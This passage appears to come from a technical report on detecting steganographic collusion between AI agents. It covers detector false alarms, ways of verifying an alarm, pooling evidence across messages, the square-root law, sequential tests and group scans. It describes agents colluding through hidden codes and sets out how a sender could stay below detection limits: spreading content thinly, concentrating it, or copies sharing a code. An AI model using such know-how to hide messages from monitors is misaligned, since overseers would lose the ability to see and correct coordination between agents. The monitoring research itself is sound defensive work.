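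Revankar and colleagues argue that this happens because the model represents both kinds of task in much the same way, and that the probe accurately reflects that similarity. They may be right, but the reviewer still gets a false alarm. Adding 200 explanations of encodings to the calibration sample cut the false-alarm rate on Mistral-7B to 5%.

If 1% of the example platform's messages involve harmless encoding, those 100,000 daily messages would produce 18,800 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 18.8%, and 5,000 at a rate of 5%. Even the result for Qwen-7B is only partly reassuring, because 46 tasks without an alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%.

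Random-looking characters, code, mathematics and foreign languages did not set off the probe on Qwen-7B. A detector that measures how predictable the words are might react differently to a hash, since no language model can predict its characters, but this is a conjecture. A reviewer can check whether a string is a file's hash by recomputing the hash from the file and comparing the two.

### Shorthand, odd wording and watermarks

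Agents that work together may also abbreviate. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents wrote in clipped capitals joined by underscores, which people could read but which looked nothing like ordinary prose. One feature in Dimgba and Williams' text detector is the share of unlikely words, meaning those with a probability below a threshold that 95% of words in clean training text exceed. Shorthand would raise that share even if it hid nothing. This might cause many false alarms in practice, though that is a conjecture, and the effect should shrink if the clean training text includes the same shorthand.

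Training may also produce strange text for no hidden purpose, as Anwar and colleagues note. They reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model whose word choices are so strange that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at a code. Some monitors ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible, and these would presumably flag such passages. Again, we can only guess how often similar text appears in messages between agents and how many alarms it causes.

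An alarm set off by a watermark is harder to classify. In one common watermarking method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. Someone with the key can later count the favoured words and infer that the model wrote the text. A code that hides a message in word choices changes the text in a similar way, so a detector for one could plausibly react to the other. The alarm would be technically correct, because the text does contain a concealed signal, but that signal only identifies the text's source. The provider could clear the alarm by running its own watermark detector, but that would not rule out a second signal in the same text.

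A message's subject may also contribute to false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors in which probes for lying also reacted to honest text that merely discussed deception. Dimgba and Williams cite a study in which filters against planted instructions flagged harmless inputs for containing words typical of attacks. Agents that do security work or discuss the monitoring itself are therefore likely to set off false alarms more often than other agents.

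### Honest agents that coordinate in private

The clearest evidence on innocent lookalikes comes from Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiment. It included agents that received an extra instruction and a private channel, as the colluders did, but had an honest motive and used the channel honestly.

Their rebuilt version of AcMAS, which flagged refusers almost as often as colluders, also flagged most of the honest coordinators:

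| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | 19% |

A colluder was 4.6 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary agent, but only 1.16 times as likely as an honest agent that coordinated in private. An alarm is therefore almost no evidence of collusion where private coordination is normal. If a tenth of a platform's honest agents coordinated in private and the rest were ordinary, that tenth would cause nearly a third of the false alarms.

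The 19% for ordinary agents partly reflects the threshold, which the researchers chose to balance precision and recall on labelled attacks, as the original detector does. A stricter threshold would flag fewer agents of every kind, but it would not help much with refusers, because the detector could barely distinguish them from colluders (AUROC 0.57, where 0.5 is chance). The original code might also give different figures.

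Training a probe on these lookalikes reduces the problem. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe, trained this way, flagged only 5% of the runs with refusers at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms overall. Their decision probe did worst on honest coordinators, and they concluded that it had learned to recognise agreement in private more than an intention to conceal.

The length of a message can mislead a detector. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, the number of messages and the size of the committee separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. A detector trained on the same two groups could learn these differences instead of anything about collusion, and would then flag honest agents whose messages are similar in length to the colluders'.

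### Stegdetect on ordinary photographs

Few detectors of hidden content have been tested on a large sample of real-world material, so Khalind and colleagues' study of the image tool Stegdetect is useful. They ran it on the 40,303 Google images and on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs from a public collection. The table gives the share of images flagged for any hiding method, whereas the earlier figures for the Google images covered only JPHide.

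| Sensitivity setting | Google images flagged | Cat and dog photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 7% |
| 1.0 (default) | 9% | 13% |
| 1.6 | 17% | 25% |
| 3.2 | 37% | 59% |
| 10 | 62% | 82% |

These figures again treat every alarm as false. They leave out another 11% of the Google images, which Stegdetect skipped as likely false positives. Khalind and colleagues recommended the default setting because false alarms rose steeply above it. They did not measure how many hidden messages each setting would catch, so the study can't show whether the default is a good compromise.

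Stegdetect also rates its confidence in each alarm from one to three stars, but even a three-star alarm can be false, so a reviewer can't avoid false alarms by opening only those. At the default setting, 31% of the JPHide alarms on Google images had three stars, as did 48% of those on the cat and dog images.

At its default setting, Stegdetect flagged 12.9% of the dog pictures and 11.0% of the cat pictures as containing content hidden with JPHide. Khalind and colleagues suggested that somebody might have processed the photographs before publishing them. A reviewer could not tell from looking at a picture whether processing or a hidden message had caused the alarm.

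### Why reading the message does not settle the matter

The same is true of text. Suppose the detector flags the update "I have completed the report and will send it soon". The reviewer sees an ordinary status update whether or not it also carries two bits for a receiver who knows the code, so rereading it will not show whether the alarm is false.

A reviewer of a well-hidden message has no visible trace to look for, because the sender meant to leave none. Poorly hidden messages are easier to recognise, but a detector is needed mainly for the well-hidden ones. Reviewers in other fields usually have evidence they can check. For example, an analyst can trace a network intrusion to the files it touched, and a doctor can order a biopsy.

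Mohsin and Rahman's experiment suggests that the visible text may contain little evidence of collusion, even when its meaning is clear. Three people judged which option each of 60 messages argued for, and their majority agreed with a language model's labels 97% of the time. The researchers also gave a classifier based on agents' public positions pairs of discussions, one with colluders and one in which agents had refused the same instruction. It identified the discussion with colluders in 67% of the 300 committee pairs and 72% of the 180 code-review pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A real reviewer would have only one discussion to judge, without a matching innocent one for comparison, although tone and wording might offer clues that the classifier lacked.

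If the best probe raised about 500 alarms a day on the example platform and 0.7% of them were true, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm because the message looked harmless would be right 99.3% of the time but would never find a hidden message. Upholding every alarm because the detector raised it would accuse almost 500 innocent pairs of agents a day. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the message to do better than either policy.

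### Recovering the code

A reviewer can best confirm that messages carry hidden content by decoding them. If one rule turns many innocent-looking updates into sensible instructions, there is little doubt.

A reviewer can seldom recognise a false alarm easily. The receivers in Dimgba and Williams' experiments needed the codebook (a list of the words that counted) and sometimes a rule for which word meant 0 and which meant 1. For another code, which hid bits in how highly the model ranked each word, the receiver needed the model itself, the original prompt, a random seed and several other settings. The researchers supplied all of these, but a reviewer starts with none of them. If the sender also encrypted the message, even the right rule would produce only random-looking bits. Failing to find a code is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

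Trying many rules creates the opposite risk. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a message conceals a particular 10-bit number, such as an account code. A wrong rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that number by accident. If the reviewer tries 1,000 independent wrong rules, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 62%. For a 40-bit number, the chance across the same 1,000 rules is about one in a billion. Accidental matches are why Provos and Honeyman could not check their alarms for OutGuess.

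The reviewer should apply the same rule, unchanged, to other messages from the same agents, because an accidental match is unlikely to repeat. The reviewer should also try the rule on unrelated messages, as Tailor and colleagues did with their 1,500 mismatched texts. Dimgba and Williams also warn that a decoder can return bits without having recovered a secret. For example, a synonym decoder will turn any sentence with the right words into zeros and ones.

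### Looking for the agreement

Two agents that use a code must have got it from somewhere, so the reviewer can search their prompts, earlier messages, shared files and tool calls for an instruction or a list of code words. A list that assigns hidden meanings to "finished" and "completed" would be strong evidence that someone prepared a channel, and the reviewer could use it to decode the messages.

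Automated searches for such instructions miss many of them. A word-count classifier that Mohsin and Rahman trained on the agents' prompts and private messages caught 49% of committee collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They point out that a monitor able to read the prompts would see the instruction. A person or a capable language model should do better than a word count, but the reviewer may have access to only one of the two agents.

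An instruction to collude doesn't prove that the agent obeyed it, since some agents in the same experiment refused. A shared vocabulary can also be innocent. Honest teams agree on abbreviations, and a project glossary may look much like a codebook. One difference is that a glossary term should match its stated meaning, while in a code the choice between synonyms depends on the hidden message.

A reviewer can test whether an agent's word choices track confidential information. Suppose "finished" appears whenever a confidential bid is above a certain price and "completed" whenever it is below. If each word is equally likely and the choice is unrelated to the price, the words would match the price in 20 messages out of 20 about once in a million. A match in five out of five would happen by chance about once in 32, which means little if the reviewer has already tried dozens of word pairs. Even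 a perfect match might have an innocent cause, such as a different template for reports on expensive projects.

The absence of an explicit agreement on a code is the weakest evidence that an alarm is false. Agents may have learned the code in training or, like the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in Dineen and colleagues' paper, developed it over repeated rounds without ever stating it.

### Checking what the receiver does with the message

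A hidden message usually has a purpose, so its effects may show in the receiver's behaviour. If an agent receives a routine update and then bids exactly one dollar above a rival's secret offer, the reviewer can ask how it arrived at that bid. The reviewer may not be able to tell from the logs alone, because the agent could have found the rival's figure in a shared database, received it from a third agent or guessed it.

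The operator can get firmer evidence by replaying the message in a controlled environment and measuring how much more it helps the receiver than it helps a sentinel that doesn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues call this difference the steganographic gap and use it to define hidden content.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on models that reason in code. In one experiment, they trained a model to track a series of coin flips by writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading the coded reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had not learned the code got only about 8% of that benefit, while one trained on just half the code words, "Sun" and "Moon", got about 71%.

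A positive gap shows that the message contains something the sentinel can't use, but a weak sentinel may produce a gap by failing to understand a difficult message that hides nothing. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sentinels. If the gap persists with a highly capable sentinel, concealment becomes the better explanation. A sentinel closely related to the receiver may instead make the gap too small. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than those based on GPT-5, possibly because they could partly read the cipher.

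A gap of zero can mislead too. The auditor has to choose a task on which the hidden information would help, and may pick the wrong one. Anwar and colleagues showed this with Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. The gap was close to zero on mathematics problems, because the numbers were still legible. It was large when the task was to tell whether the same texts mentioned being in a test. The check also misses information that the receiver saves for later, and a receiver that detects signs of an audit could deliberately perform badly.

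Some biased messages also pass because any capable reader can pick up the bias. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. It then predicted the decision from the summary with about 88% accuracy, and so did an untrained copy of the model. There was no positive gap between them, so by this definition the summaries contained nothing hidden, although an operator would want to know about them.

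In all these experiments, the researchers knew what information to test for, and the same model wrote and read the text. A reviewer investigating an alarm between two deployed agents has neither advantage. To run a similar test, the operator must also be able to run the receiver, supply its earlier context and stop it from acting on the real world.

Sampling error adds another difficulty. If the operator runs the receiver and the sentinel 100 times each with a flagged conversation and 100 times each without it, and success rates are near 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 10 percentage points. If the operator treats a gap above 20 points as confirmation, about 11 of the platform's roughly 500 daily false alarms would pass by chance. If the true gap for a hidden message were 25 points, two or three of the day's three or four true alarms would pass as well. Precision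 would rise from 0.7% to nearly 20%, but most "confirmed" cases would still be false alarms. The operator would also have to perform 200,000 runs a day. Repeating the test on the dozen or so cases that passed would take far fewer runs and would remove nearly all those that passed by chance, though not those caused by a weak sentinel.

### Rewriting the message

The reviewer can also reword the message while keeping its visible meaning, which requires no codebook or sentinel. If the receiver bids one dollar above the rival after reading "completed" and "soon", but not after reading "finished" and "shortly", the wording must have affected the bid.

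Rewriting messages can be very effective against a simple code. In Dimgba and Williams, rewriting every reply stopped nearly all full recoveries of synonym-coded messages, though they caution that a receiver may still get something useful from part of a message. Other codes may survive entirely, because a rewriter that leaves names, figures and the order of facts alone also preserves a code that uses them. Similarly, Dimgba and Williams cite work by Kirchenbauer and co-authors in which some watermarks remained detectable after people or machines had paraphrased the text, provided there was enough of it. So if the receiver behaves the same way after a rewrite, the message may be clean or the code may have survived.

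A change in behaviour after a rewrite is also ambiguous. The rewrite may have dropped a legitimate fact or instruction, even if it scored high for similarity in meaning. Language models can respond differently to two phrasings of the same request when neither contains hidden content. The reviewer should therefore rewrite the message several times and compare the resulting changes in behaviour with those the same rewriter causes with messages known to be clean.

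Anwar and colleagues discuss a version of this test that Anthropic uses to look for coded reasoning. Researchers paraphrase a model's reasoning, then train one copy of an earlier model on the original and another on the paraphrase. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained hidden information that helped it. But the paraphrase may instead have left out ordinary reasoning steps or been harder to learn from. Equal performance doesn't rule out a code either, because the code may have survived the paraphrase or the earlier model may never have learned to read it.

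### Reviewers who almost never see a true alarm

Even if a reviewer has a reliable way to check an alarm, they have to use it carefully hundreds of times for each true case. Research on other kinds of screening suggests that people don't check that many alarms carefully.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some of these misses may have been hasty keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, largely removed the rise in misses in a simple task by letting people correct their last answer.

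Radiologists at work also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

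Reading messages is closer to the task in Sawyer and Hancock (2018), *Hacking the Human*. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. But at 1%, each person saw only three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who reviews alarms for months.

On the example platform, about 0.7% of the best probe's alarms would be true, close to the lowest rate in these studies. If reviewers missed 30% of the true alarms, they would find two or three a day instead of three or four. That loss is small compared with those at other steps, and the 30% figure may not apply here, because luggage screeners and radiologists look for something visible and decide within seconds or minutes. A reviewer who runs a fixed series of tests has less chance to overlook anything. One who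 only skims the message will probably miss far more than 30%, because the hidden content isn't visible.

Alarm fatigue affects whether the reviewer runs the tests. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people's work on a main task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none.

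If the platform's reviewers did the same at 0.7%, they would properly investigate three or four of the day's 500 alarms and find a true one about every 40 days. The rates in the experiment were much higher than 0.7%, and its participants, unlike professional reviewers, did not have to answer for the alarms they skipped. Still, the experiment supports Axelsson's worry that people stop responding to a system whose alarms are mostly false. An operator can find out how its own staff behave by planting hidden messages with a known code among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

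## Does combining evidence across messages and agents help?

Reviewers would get fewer false alarms if the detector gathered more evidence before raising an alarm. A sign too weak to justify an alarm on one message may be convincing if it recurs throughout a conversation. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) works this out for images, using the example of a criminal who hides data in some of the many pictures on his computer. If investigators test each picture separately, they will get many alarms even if the owner is innocent. Ker instead combined the scores of all the pictures into one test of whether any of them carried hidden data, which he called pooled steganalysis. The test does not identify which pictures contain the data.

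### Twenty weak signs in one conversation

Suppose the example platform has a weak detector. Its scores for clean messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and hidden content raises the mean to 1. The two curves overlap so much that the AUROC is only 0.76.

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a threshold of 4.26. Only about 0.05% of hidden messages score that high, so the platform would get 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every 18 days.

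The detector was useless on single messages, but it does better when it averages the 20 scores in each conversation. Chance variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average is 1/√20, or about 0.22. If all 20 messages carry hidden content, the average still rises by 1, which is now about 4.5 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations, the detector catches 58% of the conversations with hidden content. That makes about three true alarms and five false ones a day, a precision of 37%.

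The gain depends on how many of the messages carry content. If *k* of *m* messages do, and each one's score rises by δ, then

recall = Φ(*k*δ/√*m* − *z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is 4.26 for this false-alarm rate. With content in only 5 of the 20 messages, recall falls to about 0.08%. The 15 clean messages add noise and no evidence.

Another way to combine the scores is to take the highest one in the conversation. The table compares the two rules at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations.

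| Where the hidden content is | Recall from the average | Recall from the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 messages, each score raised by 1 | 58% | 0.1% |
| 10 messages, each raised by 1 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 5 messages, each raised by 1 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1 message, raised by 5 | 0.08% | 54% |

The average score is the same whether the sender spreads a given amount of content over five messages or puts it all in one. Ker found this for images too. He also tried counting the scores above zero, which ignores how far above zero they are, and a likelihood-ratio test that estimates both the share of images in use and how full they are. Against the count, the sender does best to fill a few images completely. In his experiments, this was also the best tactic against the likelihood-ratio test, although his theory predicts that very small amounts are safer spread thinly. He found the advantage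 of concentrating content counterintuitive.

Rose and colleagues make the same point about agents that collude over time. The highest score is the best evidence if agents collude rarely but leave a strong trace, and the sum is the best evidence if they collude constantly but faintly. They know of no single test that is best in every case. An operator can hedge by running both rules and allowing each rule half of the false alarms. The average would then still catch 52% of the conversations in the first row, and the highest score would catch 49% of those in the last.

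Which case is more likely depends on how much a single item can hold. Steinebach and colleagues expect only a few images in a social-media channel to carry hidden content, because one image has plenty of room. A status update with two pairs of synonyms holds two bits, so a sender with 40 bits to send would need 20 such updates. Averaging should therefore be more useful for text than for images, at least against simple codes.

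### Correlated errors and small biases

The figures above assume that scores are normally distributed and independent, but errors within a conversation are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two scores in a conversation is 0.1, the standard deviation of the conversation's average score is 0.38 instead of 0.22. An operator who kept the threshold calculated for independent scores would get about 3,100 false alarms a day instead of five.

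Resetting the threshold would bring the false alarms back to five but cut recall from 58% to about 5%. Longer conversations would help only a little, because the shared part of the error never averages out. With a correlation of 0.1, recall would reach only about 14% even in an endless conversation with hidden content in every message.

A small bias does even more damage. If a prompt update raised the scores of all clean messages by 0.2, the false-alarm rate for single messages would rise from 1 to 2.4 in 100,000. For averages of 20 messages, it would rise by a factor of about 37, to some 190 false alarms a day on a platform with 30,000 agents each sending about 333 messages a day. If the detector averaged a full day of each agent's messages, the same bias would set off an alarm on 27% of the agents.

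Ker encountered this problem in his own experiments. His detector estimated the share of an image's capacity that was in use. On the 14,000 photographs in his main test, its average error on clean images was 0.00018, too small to matter. On some other types of image it was 0.005 or more, which would cause a great many false alarms in a pooled test. The scores alone can't distinguish such a bias from a sender who uses 0.5% of the capacity of every image.

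He suggested two remedies. The operator can subtract the largest plausible bias, but will then miss any sender who stays below it. Or the operator can estimate the bias from the suspect's own images. This still exposes a sender who hides content in only a few images, because those stand out from the rest, but it misses one who uses them all. For agents, the second remedy would mean comparing each agent with its own past, and an agent that had used a code since its first day would look normal.

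### The square-root law

Pooling also limits how much a sender can hide over time. Suppose that an agent sends *N* messages and raises the score of each by δ. The average of the scores then moves by δ√*N* standard deviations. To keep the risk of detection constant, the agent has to keep this product at some constant *c*, so δ can be no more than *c*/√*N*. If the amount hidden in a message is proportional to δ, the total over all *N* messages is proportional to

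*N* × *c*/√*N* = *c*√*N*.

The total an agent can safely hide therefore grows with the square root of the number of messages. Ker called this surprising, since one might expect twice as many messages to hold twice as much.

On the example platform, one unit of hidden content is the amount that raises a message's score by 1. When the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, an agent that accepts a 1% risk of detection can hide about 8.7 units in 20 messages. In 2,000 messages it can hide about 87 units, which is only ten times the content in a hundred times as many messages. The amount it can hide per message at that risk falls from 0.43 units to 0.04.

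Ker's image experiments fit this pattern. He ran tens of millions of tests on a well-known and fairly crude hiding method. Single images were never enough for a reliable verdict. Even when the images with hidden data were filled to capacity, a threshold that missed half of them flagged about 2 clean images in 10,000. His pooled tests were still unreliable with 10 images at 1% of capacity, 100 images at 0.3% and 1,000 images at 0.1%, but improved rapidly as he added more. Those three cases contain a total of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 full image of hidden data. From the first to the last, the number of images rises a hundredfold and the total hidden data about tenfold, as the law predicts.

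Ker derived the law for particular tests and left a general proof to later work. The law also depends on the detector's errors. If extreme errors are common enough that their variance is infinite, as he found for the detector in his experiments, averaging accumulates evidence more slowly. Under his fitted curve, a sender with a hundred times as many images could hide about 17 times as much from an averaging test. In theory, his likelihood-ratio test, which gives less weight to extreme scores, did not have this problem.

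### A limit on every detector

The relative entropy ε between clean messages and messages with hidden content limits how much a more sophisticated detector can improve on a simple average. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* gives the bound β ≤ α + √(ε/2), where β is recall and α is the false-alarm rate. For ε = 0.005 nats, recall is at most about 5% when false alarms are very rare.

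A sharper limit comes from the model that Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, uses to define how secure a hiding method is. For any detector,

α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

As α approaches zero, the first term vanishes and the second becomes −ln(1 − β). Rearranging gives

β ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

For ε = 0.005, recall cannot exceed about 0.5%, a tenth of what the looser bound allows.

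Pooling messages raises this ceiling on recall because relative entropy adds up over independent messages. For 20 such messages, the total is 0.1 and recall can be at most 9.5%. Raising the ceiling to 50% takes 139 messages. If an operator sees only five of the 20 messages, the total falls to about 0.025 and the ceiling to 2.5%.

Real detectors may fall far short of the ceiling. For normal scores, ε is δ²/2, so a relative entropy of 0.005 corresponds to a shift of 0.1. A detector that averages such scores needs about 1,800 messages to reach 50% recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, thirteen times the minimum of 139. The square-root law also follows from the formula δ²/2. Halving the content in each message cuts its relative entropy to a quarter, so accumulating the same total takes four times as many messages.

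If a code leaves the distribution of messages exactly as it was, ε is zero for every message, so pooling any number of independent messages will not detect it. But senders may fail to keep their messages independent. Ker pointed out that someone who reuses one secret key might alter the same pixels in every image, which could amplify the traces across a batch. Two agents that reuse one codebook take a similar risk.

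### Ranking whole actors

A further step is to pool everything one user sends. In *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, Ker and Pevný (2012) tried this on real pictures from a social network, with up to 4,000 users and up to 200 images per user. Their method looks for the user whose images differ most from everyone else's, and it needs no examples of hidden messages.

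Pevný's final report on the project, *Universal Batch Steganalysis* (2014), describes the steps. First, software reduces each image to 274 measurements that respond more to hidden data than to what the picture shows. Next, it calculates a distance between every two users, called the "maximum mean discrepancy", by comparing how similar images are within each user's collection with how similar they are across the two collections. Finally, it gives each user a "local outlier factor", which is roughly the user's distance from its nearest neighbours divided by their distance from theirs. An ordinary user scores about 1, while a user three times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs scores about 3. The investigator starts with the highest-scoring user.

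When a guilty user hid moderate amounts of data, the method could pick them out from thousands of others who sent hundreds of thousands of images. The ranking of users got worse when the number of measurements per image rose to 7,850, because the noise in the measurements added up. Pevný and Ker then looked for combinations of measurements that respond strongly to hidden data but vary little among clean images. With these, the ranking singled out the guilty user almost every time, even when the user hid data with a different method from the one used to choose the combinations.

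*The Steganographer is the Outlier* (Ker and Pevný, 2014) lists natural differences between innocent users as one of the method's main difficulties. An innocent user with an unusual camera is also an outlier. For agents, the same would apply to the only customer who writes in Welsh or uses a rare tool. A ranking also puts somebody first even when everyone is innocent, so it gives reviewers an order to work in but no false-alarm rate.

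The opposite failure is also possible. Nearly all the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model. If hundreds of copies adopted the same code, they would be one another's nearest neighbours, and each would look ordinary. The experiments on social-network images had only one guilty user to find, so they did not test this case.

Pooling messages by agent raises the base rate on the example platform but dilutes the signal. If the five conversations with hidden content involve ten different agents, the base rate is 1 in 3,000 among agents, compared with 1 in 100,000 among conversations. But each agent has about 33 conversations a day, so only about 10 of the 333 messages from one of these ten agents contain hidden content. The agent's average score for the day shifts by only 0.55 standard deviations, and recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is 0.01%, compared with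 58% for single conversations. If the agent kept sending hidden content at this rate, the operator would need about two months of its messages to reach 50% recall.

### Searching for a group of unknown size

Collusion involves at least two agents, and the operator rarely knows how many. A scan statistic handles this by trying every possible group and keeping the most suspicious one. Epidemiologists and others have long used such statistics to find clusters on maps. Mohsin and Rahman applied two of them to the scores that their probes gave to committee members. The simpler one calculates, for each possible group,

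*S* = (average score of the group − average score of the others) / √(1/*g* + 1/*h*),

where *g* is the number of agents in the group and *h* the number outside it. The denominator keeps very small groups from winning just because their averages vary more.

Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2. The top agent alone gives *S* = 2.1, the top two give 3.1, and the top three give 2.2, so the scan selects the top two. The most suspicious group of any size is made up of the highest scorers, so software only has to sort the agents and check one group of each size. With eight agents, that means checking 7 groups instead of 254.

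The second statistic is a likelihood ratio. It estimates how much more likely a colluder is than an honest agent to produce each score, then adds up the evidence from every agent whose score is more typical of a colluder.

Neither scan caught more collusion than a rule that used only the highest score in the committee. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the highest-score rule caught 86% of attempts, the likelihood-ratio scan 85% and the simpler scan 76%. This is likely because one colluder's score was usually high enough to trigger an alarm on its own, so the others' scores added little. Scans should do better when each agent leaves only a faint trace, but that was not tested on these committees.

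The scans were better at identifying the colluders. The simpler scan identified them exactly without being given their number, and the likelihood-ratio scan came close. A rule from NARCBench that assumes two colluders failed on larger groups. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the scans mostly picked out the agents that had received the instruction to collude, because that is what the probe detects. Without such an instruction, the identifications might be much less reliable.

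### Accumulating evidence over sessions

A sender who knows that the detector judges each conversation separately can spread a message over many of them, so the operator has to carry evidence from one conversation to the next. Averaging the evidence works if the operator decides in advance how many messages to wait for. If the operator instead runs an ordinary test after every message and stops at the first alarm, even clean traffic will eventually cross the threshold.

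Sequential tests solve this problem. In the classic one, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, the operator keeps a running product that starts at 1. For each new message, the operator calculates how many times more probable its score is if the message carries hidden content than if it is clean, and multiplies the product by that number. Rose and colleagues explain that if the operator raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the operator watches.

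For the weak detector on the example platform, a message with score *x* multiplies the product by e^(*x* − 1/2). To raise an alarm at 100,000, the (*x* − 1/2) terms must add up to ln 100,000, or 11.5. Hidden messages add 0.5 on average and clean ones subtract 0.5, so the test needs about 23 hidden messages in a row. If the same 500,000 pairs of agents talked every day, the operator could watch them all indefinitely and expect no more than five false alarms in total, instead of five a day.

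However, the test has to match the sender's behaviour. If only a quarter of the messages carry content, the sum falls by 0.25 per message on average, so the pair looks increasingly innocent. An operator who calculates the probability of each score assuming that one message in four carries content would catch such a pair after about 290 messages, or 15 conversations. If bias made the scores of clean messages 0.2 too high, the chance of ever flagging an innocent pair could rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

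Often the operator has no reliable formula for these probabilities. Rose and colleagues give a recipe that needs only a p-value for each conversation, meaning the chance that a clean conversation would score at least as high. It turns the p-value *p* into the multiplier

(1 − *p* + *p* ln *p*) / (*p* (ln *p*)²).

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the running product by about 4.5, while one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. Reaching 100,000 would take eight conversations in a row with p-values of 0.01. This method is slower than a test designed for one particular code. Its false-alarm guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid given everything that came before.

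A running product is also slow to detect a change. After 1,000 clean messages, the sum for a pair of agents on the platform would be about −500. If the agents then started to use a code, the test would need more than 1,000 hidden messages to detect it. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero, so it would again need only about 23 hidden messages.

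CUSUM's guarantee is weaker, however, because it keeps restarting and so will eventually flag every innocent pair. The threshold only determines how often. At a threshold of 11.5, clean traffic would set off at most about one alarm per 100,000 messages, or 100 a day on the platform. Raising the threshold to 14.5 would reduce this to five a day, but detection would take about 29 hidden messages instead of 23.

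There is little evidence yet on how much these methods help with agents. Mohsin and Rahman tried CUSUM and other ways of combining rounds, but the live alarm they report uses only the latest round. It caught 93% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, usually in the same round that the instruction arrived, so there was usually no need to wait for more rounds. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes sequential tests for content that agents spread over several sessions, but includes no measurements of them.

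### 450 million pairs

So far the operator has known which two agents to examine together, because they were talking to each other. Colluding agents may instead communicate through a third agent or a shared file. To find them, the operator might have to test every possible pair. With 30,000 agents, there are 30,000 × 29,999 / 2, or about 450 million, pairs.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per pair, one search would produce 4,500 false alarms, nine days' work for the platform's reviewers. To keep it to five, the rate would have to be about 1 in 90 million, and the threshold would rise from 4.26 to 5.59 standard deviations. For a guilty pair with 20 hidden messages and no clean ones mixed in, recall would fall from 58% to 13%. (Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false, known as false-discovery control, instead of their number.)

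Raising the number of hidden messages from 20 to 34 would bring recall back to 58%. Although there are 900 times as many pairs as daily conversations, the search needs only about 70% more evidence because the tail of a bell curve falls so steeply. For groups of three, of which there are about 4.5 trillion, reaching the same recall would take about 52 messages.

That calculation relies on the scores still following a bell curve more than five standard deviations from the mean, which nobody can check without hundreds of millions of clean examples. It also doesn't account for the overlap between pairs. Each agent belongs to 29,999 pairs, so one innocent agent with an odd style could set off thousands of alarms at once. Reviewers would need to see such alarms grouped by agent.

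If a group can be any size, the number of possible groups has more than 9,000 digits. Sorting the agents by score still finds the most suspicious group quickly, but with so many candidates, the best one will look suspicious by chance. To correct for this, one can run the same scan on clean traffic and see how high the best score usually gets. But a scan of the whole platform yields only one such score a day, so calibrating it to a 1% false-alarm rate would take at least 99 clean days.

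It is usually better to score fewer pairs of agents. The operator could score only the pairs that talk to each other, of which there are no more than 500,000 on any day, and those that use the same files or tools. This would miss agents that communicate in a way the operator hasn't thought of, but it would remove most of the 450 million pairs before the detector scored anything.

### Knowing who sent what

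All of these methods require the operator to know which messages belong together. Ker and Pevný assume that the investigator knows who sent every image. That assumption is usually reasonable on a social network, because people tend to keep their accounts. But an operator can start an agent for one task and delete it an hour later, and the next agent may have a new name but the same model, memory and instructions.

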